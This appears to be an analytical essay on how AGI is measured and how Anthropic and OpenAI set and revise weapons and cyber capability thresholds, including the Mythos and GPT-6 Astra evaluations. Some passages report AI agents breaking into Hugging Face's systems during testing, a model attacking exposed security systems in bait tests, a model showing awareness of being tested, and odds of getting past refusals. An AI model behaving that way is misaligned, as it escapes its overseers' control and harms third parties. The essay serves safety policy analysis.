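| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but none of the 30-point gain came from storing memories, where both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this gap perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Developers can partly hide it by giving a model a very long text to work from, but the researchers expect this to fail on tasks that take days or weeks. They warn that a model could score 90% overall while having something like amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

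### Two models with the same average

Hypothetical model A scores 100% on the first five domains in the table and 20% on the other five, and hypothetical model B does the reverse. Both average 60%. A could draft a difficult contract but would forget the client by the next day. B could monitor a warehouse's cameras for a month and remember every delivery, but could hardly write the report. An employer who saw only the 60% would not know which one to use. A third model, C, that scores 60% on every domain would have the same average.

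Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets brilliance in one domain cancel out failure in another. The paper uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula needs a separate definition at p = 0, where M(p) is the geometric mean. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1.

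| Model | First five domains | Last five domains | Ordinary average | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 20% | 100% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The new measure separates C from the uneven models. It still can't tell A from B, because it treats all ten domains alike.

On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (Fourati's figure for the total) to 24%. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16%. If the replacement number were a hundred times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 10%, though the 24% would change much less.

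### Why keep the word

Ten scores describe a model better than "AGI" does, but "AGI" is a better name for a goal. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Brockman now calls the term a "mission concept". A goal can be useful without an exact test for when it has been met, just as someone can set out to learn French without first defining fluency. Aguilera Briones similarly considers the term indispensable to current debate but unfit, as it stands, for deciding whether a given system qualifies.

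Contracts and treaties may need a yes-or-no label for a more practical reason, because duties have to begin or end at some identifiable event. The parties can use a date instead, as OpenAI and Microsoft now do for the payments. Both companies can plan around 2030, but the payments no longer depend on whether AI stalls or transforms the economy before then. A treaty that takes effect when AI reaches some level of ability could not rely on a date, because nobody knows when that will happen.

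The October 2025 agreement suggests how such an event could work. Independent experts can study all of a model's strengths and weaknesses and still give a single yes-or-no answer. The parties would have to agree on the definition beforehand, or each would argue for the one that suited it. To prevent a particular harm, a narrower event than AGI would probably be better. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to AI that could engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen and AI that could run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and either could arrive before AGI.

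## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and weapons thresholds

Anthropic built its safety policy around narrow events of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, named certain dangerous abilities in advance and required stronger safeguards for models that had them. By July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version. The revisions show what happened when the company tried to apply fixed thresholds to real models, and why some people think it should have kept to them anyway.

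### Levels borrowed from the laboratory

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the four biosafety levels used by American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each biosafety level has its own required precautions. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems, such as a chess program, that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 covered models that made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be like.

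The levels worked as if-then commitments that required Anthropic to have specific safeguards if a model reached a certain ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The comparison with laboratories is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is handling, and other people have already worked out how dangerous that microbe is. A developer has to discover what a new model can do, and the model may be in use for months before that work is finished.

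In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term AI Safety Level (ASL), which now refers only to a set of safeguards and not to a kind of model. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the one below, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed four thresholds. The policy uses CBRN to mean chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

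| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and against theft of the weights |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4, still to be specified |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 protection against theft, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
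| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 protection against theft, plus a similar written case |

Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, by showing that it was far enough below. If Anthropic could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used this rule to move up a level in May 2025. It tested Claude Opus 4 on several stages of biological weapons work and could not rule out that the model gave the kind of uplift that called for ASL-3, though it had not established that the model did. It therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, as the weapons section of the model's *System card* explains. OpenAI made a similar "cannot rule out" finding about GPT-5.3-Codex the following year.

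The main new safeguards were filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and Anthropic later said that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. A developer can tolerate a false positive when it only results in a somewhat overcautious filter. At ASL-4, the rule could have required protection against theft by governments, which would have made a false positive far more expensive.

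### A survey of 16 employees

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had reached the AI research thresholds by showing that it was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By February 2026 this no longer worked, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored so close to the maximum on most of the automated tests that the results couldn't distinguish a good assistant from a replacement for a researcher.

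Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. According to the model's system card, Anthropic based this decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them believed that better software and tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

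A median of 100% means that the typical respondent thought the model doubled their output. The threshold requires full automation, so the model could change the work of the whole research staff without reaching it. The sample was also small, and the respondents worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer. Even if one in six employees had thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time.

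METR criticised Anthropic for using such a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic also had doubts, and wrote in its log of policy updates that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 regardless of whether the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the report was close to what the policy would have required above the threshold, so it mattered less that nobody could tell whether the model had crossed it.

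### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole scheme. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company could not say with confidence whether they had passed them.

Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Anthropic's models could now pass most of the company's quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

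Anthropic's announcement mostly blames the immature science of testing for the ambiguity, but better tests would not settle how much help counts as "significant".

The ambiguity also weakened the thresholds' political effect. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. A finding of "we cannot rule it out" led Anthropic to switch on its own filters, but it gave outsiders only a weak reason to act. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, citing a RAND report that described the strongest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

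Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the thresholds, and Anthropic must still say which ones its models have crossed. Earlier versions listed the controls required above each threshold, but the policy now recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models with their safeguards in place. System cards now put less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

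A risk report can hold much more information than a level. It can describe a model that is dangerous but well guarded, or two moderate risks that make each other worse. But a report is much harder to check, because anyone can see whether a company has implemented a listed control, while people can disagree about how strong an argument is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the arguments.

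### CB-1 and CB-2

The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. As originally worded, it applied to a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

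Anthropic first applied these definitions to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. For several tests, it specified in advance a result it would consider notable.

| Test | Notable result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.483 | 0.574 |
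| Critical errors in a written laboratory protocol, out of 18 possible | Fewer than 1.8 on average | 6.6 | 4.3 |

On the first task, the two models scored 0.02 points apart, on opposite sides of the cut-point, and Anthropic did not base any decision on that result. The protocol trial was more informative because it measured what people could do with the model's help. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult procedure that other scientists had already published. Those who used Mythos Preview did much better than those who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one contained two errors, either of which would have made it fail.

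Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to grade the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those a world-leading specialist could provide. The company would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

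Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed CB-1, and applied strong safeguards anyway. It was more confident that the model had not passed CB-2, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good plans from bad ones. But the company wrote that "under a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met the CB-2 definition, since they made the relevant people more productive in general. Anthropic had meant a much stronger effect, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said that it would probably rewrite the threshold.

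### The new wording of CB-2

The rewrite came on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3.

| | Before version 3.3 | From version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Stand in for one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists, from design through to use |
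| How much harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with what | Not stated in the definition | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic describes the change as a clarification of what it had always meant. Anthropic believed its earlier arguments that the threshold had not been crossed would apply equally well under the new definition.

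That is a fair account of the intention, because Anthropic had explained it in April, along with the expert grades that would count as evidence, but it is a less convincing account of the wording. The new definition requires much more help from the model, which makes the threshold harder to reach, but it also accepts a smaller disaster, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Because these are different quantities, nobody can say in general whether the threshold rose or fell. It clearly rose, though, for a model that speeds up an expert team without replacing its experts.

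The new wording is easier to apply. If two evaluators disagree about whether a team would still need to recruit a specialist, they can look for evidence, whereas a disagreement about "significantly" may never be resolved. There are still borderline cases. For example, a model could replace the specialist in nine consultations out of ten, and it is unclear from the definition whether that would make it a functional substitute.

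### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Two weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, available only to vetted partners, had some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair treated the model as having CB-1 abilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

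This was close to the old definition of CB-2, but that definition also required a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. An outsider who compared the April definition with the June finding would still have had good reason to ask whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic reached the same verdict for Mythos 5.1 in September. It judged that the model had the CB-1 ability, whereas it had only treated Mythos 5 as having it. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

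Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably did not cross CB-2, but they had concerns about how Anthropic reached that conclusion. It relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten people, and only three experts had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. On one automated test, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, which could have made the model look weaker than it was. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks.

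The newest system card covers Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Mythos 5.2 is a less restricted form of the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for it. Anthropic again found that the model did not cross CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results of the exercises behind that finding. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors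 of judgment throughout.

Mowshowitz agrees that CB-2 remains uncrossed but asks what higher number would have changed the answer. Anthropic had named such a number for the expert grades in April, but it gave none for time saved, which rose from 8.4 days to 15.

### The uneven burden of proof

Evidence that a model has not crossed a weapons threshold is much easier to find than evidence that it has. Making a weapon takes many steps, most of which can fail, so evaluators can conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold if they find one essential step where its help is inadequate. Before concluding that it has crossed, they need evidence about nearly the whole process, including practical work that they can't safely or legally carry out in full.

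The protocol trial shows how strongly this favours "not crossed". Mythos Preview reduced the average number of critical errors from 6.6 to 4.3 out of 18. If we assume for simplicity that errors at the 18 points are independent and equally likely, the chance of getting any one point right rises from 63% to 76%. The chance of getting all 18 right rises from about 0.03% to 0.7%, roughly 27 times as high. But with only a dozen participants, an evaluator looking for a complete protocol would probably find none with or without the model.

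A defensible reason to count a single gap so heavily is that a weapon with one essential part missing does not work, and most people who try to build one would not know how to supply that part. This argument is strongest for CB-1, which concerns amateurs. It is weaker for CB-2, because a well-resourced team might have its own expert for the one step that the model gets wrong. In Anthropic's trial, biologists without weapons experience never produced a plan free of critical flaws, but specialists could consistently construct largely feasible ones. The company took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. If so, a gap in what the model can do alone is weak evidence of what it can do for a team that already has most of the skills.

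The new wording increases the imbalance because it sets the threshold at replacing a specialist throughout the entire process. Version 2.2 had the opposite effect, because any failure to rule out a threshold counted as crossing it. If that rule had still applied in June, the "much less clear judgment" about Mythos 5 might well have counted as a crossing. Version 3 has no such default, so the threshold could be judged "not crossed" despite the doubt.

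Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons as well as known ones, even though its verdict was "not crossed". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points this out in proposing additional warning levels below the main thresholds. The verdict probably affected the safeguards less than its place in the system card suggests, but it has more effect on outsiders who read only the verdict.

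### A danger with no threshold

In testing, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and gave access only to a small group of partners, who were to use it for defence. The decision had nothing to do with either weapons threshold, and a footnote in the system card says it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

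Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further study, because Anthropic did not know where to set a threshold or whether the same skills would help defenders just as much. The current version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. A model can therefore be too dangerous to sell without crossing a threshold that requires Anthropic to withhold it. OpenAI's scheme does have a cybersecurity category, so the two companies' labels do not cover the same risks.

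Anthropic withheld the model anyway, because people with good judgment recognized a danger that the categories didn't cover. But nobody outside the company could have predicted that decision from the policy, and nobody could have held the company to it if a rival's launch had made a general release more tempting.

### A fence on a slope

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explained in *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012) why an arbitrary line can be worth defending. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi might reasonably accept, since he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and could do a lot of good with the money. But each pill makes him mind murder slightly less, so each further offer is easier to accept. His best plan is to choose a stopping point before he takes the first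 pill, say 95% of his original reluctance, and to refuse all further offers once he reaches it. The choice of 95% is arbitrary, but the plan works only if he treats it as settled.

The term "Schelling fence" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on a point because each expects the others to choose it. Such a fence addresses problems like that of a dieter deciding whether to eat a single chocolate, where no one step does any harm, so only a rule about all the steps can help.

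An AI developer has similar reasons to distrust its future judgment. A narrow reading of "significantly" will look most reasonable when a model is nearly ready, because by then the company has spent the money, customers are waiting, and a competitor may be about to launch. If the company published the threshold and its consequence years earlier, employees and outsiders can object when it starts looking for reasons to relax them.

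Anthropic's experience provides some evidence that a vague threshold can lead a company to improve its safeguards, at least where those safeguards are feasible. Anthropic calls its original policy a "forcing function" and says that having to comply with ASL-3 drove it to develop better filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

A threshold is less useful if the company it binds can change it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected it. It rewrote CB-2 two weeks before Mythos 5. Both changes have plausible justifications, and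 Anthropic published both. But a company that wanted to avoid a threshold would also have plausible justifications, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

Critics have objected most to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. In November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the unilateral commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including some who want AI to advance faster.

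Anthropic had already argued, when it changed the policy, that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is right, and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

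The disagreement is partly about what a lone pause would achieve. Anthropic's argument is strong if rivals would fill the gap. But if a public halt by a leading company would alarm governments or shame competitors into following, the promise to pause was worth keeping, and even the prospect of a halt might have had some effect. Nobody has tried a pause at this scale. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to keep it, which is more honest than breaking it under pressure, but a promise that lasts only until it looks likely to require a sacrifice is a weak constraint.

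Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. These promises answer the objection about rivals, but they depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic admits it often won't know.

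They also depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model can do this by doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has revised the threshold's definition twice since February, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since July, the definition has excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress from accelerating. In November, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Even if METR's factor measured exactly what the policy asks about, that range includes values both below and above the required doubling. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it is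 also the company that would have to delay.

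## OpenAI's High and Critical levels and the Astra model

OpenAI also judges its own models. In September 2026 it found that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety policy, in cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI says its rules allowed this because they base release on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

### From four levels to two

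OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, both with and without safeguards, and could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped "low" and "medium" because those levels had played no part in the company's work. OpenAI also stopped rerunning ability tests on models with their safeguards on, an approach it now called flawed. Since April 2025, High and Critical have described what a model can do with its safeguards off, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately.

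Dropping the two lower levels made little difference, because no release decision had depended on whether a model was Low or Medium. But the labels no longer distinguish a model just below High from a far less dangerous system, such as a chess program.

The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three areas.

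| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
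| AI that improves AI | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended computers could endanger the company training it. Under the framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

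OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, but test scores alone do not decide the level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs the scores with the other evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

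### High as a precaution

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though any new model might reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it applied that label to GPT-5.3-Codex.

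A precautionary label still creates duties. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with the Codex release, and so possibly violating California's new AI safety law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI denied the accusation. A violation could cost the company millions of dollars, so developers have some reason to delay applying a label they can still dispute.

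A precautionary label can apply even when there is a lot of doubt about whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI treated two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in biology based on these results from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Biology test | Indicative threshold for High | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
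| Questions on published laboratory protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Each model passed two of the four thresholds, and Sol missed one of the other two by less than a point. Both models would qualify as High if passing one threshold were enough, but neither would if all four were required.

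### Two ways to be Critical

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to use tools, without human intervention, to find flaws unknown to a system's makers and turn them into attacks of "all severity levels" that work on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out an entire attack of a new kind against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

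OpenAI gives no number for "many". "Hardened" means engineers have removed weaknesses from a system and added protections, which they can do to varying degrees. "Critical systems" might mean only power grids and hospitals, or it might include a web browser that billions of people use. "Without human intervention" also has borderline cases, since someone has to give the model its task and may have to restart it.

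Either condition is enough for Critical, so OpenAI has to rule out both before it can rule out that level. If its experts saw a 30% chance that a model met each condition, and the two chances were independent, the chance that it met at least one would be 51%. The real figure would be lower because the two skills tend to go together, but a developer could think each condition is unlikely to be met and still have good reason to treat the model as Critical.

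### From "cannot rule out" to release

Shortly before OpenAI reached its first finding about Astra, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by stopping much of its research computing while it improved security.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

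On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI upgraded its finding from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

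OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in August mainly to the Hugging Face break-in, and might well have paused without any finding about Astra. The Critical label had narrower effects. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already required monitoring when it trained or tested strong models with tools, and from 7 August it extended this to all use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security to work on Astra, which paused a significant number of projects until staff could move them to safer systems. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

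OpenAI took on these burdens while it was still unsure about Astra. If it had waited until it was confident, Astra would have run under weaker rules for another 25 days.

### A perfect score and fresher tests

The most widely reported evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. This test covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to build a working attack that exploits it, earning partial credit for intermediate steps.

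Astra's ExploitBench score is weaker evidence than it seems. The benchmark gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds completely, so a model with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would earn full credit on about 97% of flaws. The flaws were also old enough to have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but recalled a different one and exploited that instead. ExploitBench also supplies known flaws, while the definition of Critical concerns unknown ones.

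To prevent Astra from relying on flaws it had memorized, OpenAI assembled a new test set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while writing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is closer to what the definition requires.

Experts at OpenAI then gave Astra two real targets in a laboratory, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public one. They asked Astra to try the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system, in a hardened configuration, from an ordinary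 user's account.

These assessments are much stronger evidence than the perfect score, because the targets were real and the flaws were new. A tester can safely attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works, so a finding of "meets" is easier to support in cybersecurity than in biology.

But two successful targets are not obviously "many", and the request to try the public version might count as human intervention. The outside firm Irregular found evidence on both sides. On 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which supports "many". But Irregular saw no attack succeed against a "fully hardened" target, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges.

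Irregular's results count against the first condition if "hardened" means what Irregular calls "fully hardened", but OpenAI's own tests support the condition if the word means having the normal protections of a current browser. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. It explained briefly that Astra can attack "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance, which resembles the first condition but leaves out "critical" and "all severity levels". With evidence this close to the definition, the cautious reading was better because a wrong "not Critical" could have left Astra with too little protection.

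### Different models under the same label

OpenAI labeled GPT-5.3-Codex High in February 2026, when the model had solved none of Irregular's harder multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, also labeled High, solved six of ten challenges in Irregular's test of long attacks. Astra solved nine of those ten. On that test, the move from High to Critical was smaller than the progress between the two models labeled High.

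Astra's abilities are also uneven. It scored 100% on Irregular's short tests of vulnerability research and network attacks but 52% on evading detection, about the same as the two Codex models, though Irregular may have changed the challenges since then. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a broader test that gives no partial credit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In biology, it fell below the provisional Critical thresholds on all four tests that OpenAI now uses.

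The levels also don't measure how a model tends to behave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In this respect Sol, the model rated High, was more dangerous. But Astra's result may partly reflect awareness that it was being tested. In a separate simulation of coding work, its written reasoning showed such awareness in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Sol.

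### The same model with different access

For the cybersecurity results in its September announcement, OpenAI tested the models through Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved users who work on defence. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses much more. OpenAI compared how often the models completed two kinds of work that both attackers and defenders do.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Astra, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
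|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a flaw can be exploited | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

A user of Sol with Daybreak Blue can get far more help with these tasks than an ordinary user of Astra, although Sol is rated High and Astra is rated Critical. In the first row, results differ by about 90 percentage points depending on access and by two or three depending on the model. A product's access rules are therefore a better guide to how dangerous it is than its model's level.

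On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The attacker would also face filters that block answers and might lose their account. Someone who stole the model's weights would face neither obstacle and could retrain the model to stop refusing.

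This is why OpenAI rates models with their safeguards off. The rating is the right basis for deciding how well to protect the weights and the company's own computers. But it cannot show whether a particular product is safe to sell, because that also depends on who can use the product, what it refuses and how quickly someone would notice misuse.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that Critical models "should be treated with extreme caution". It then released its first Critical model two days after confirming the model's level. A reader who took "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to release" could reasonably conclude that the label failed the first time OpenAI used it.

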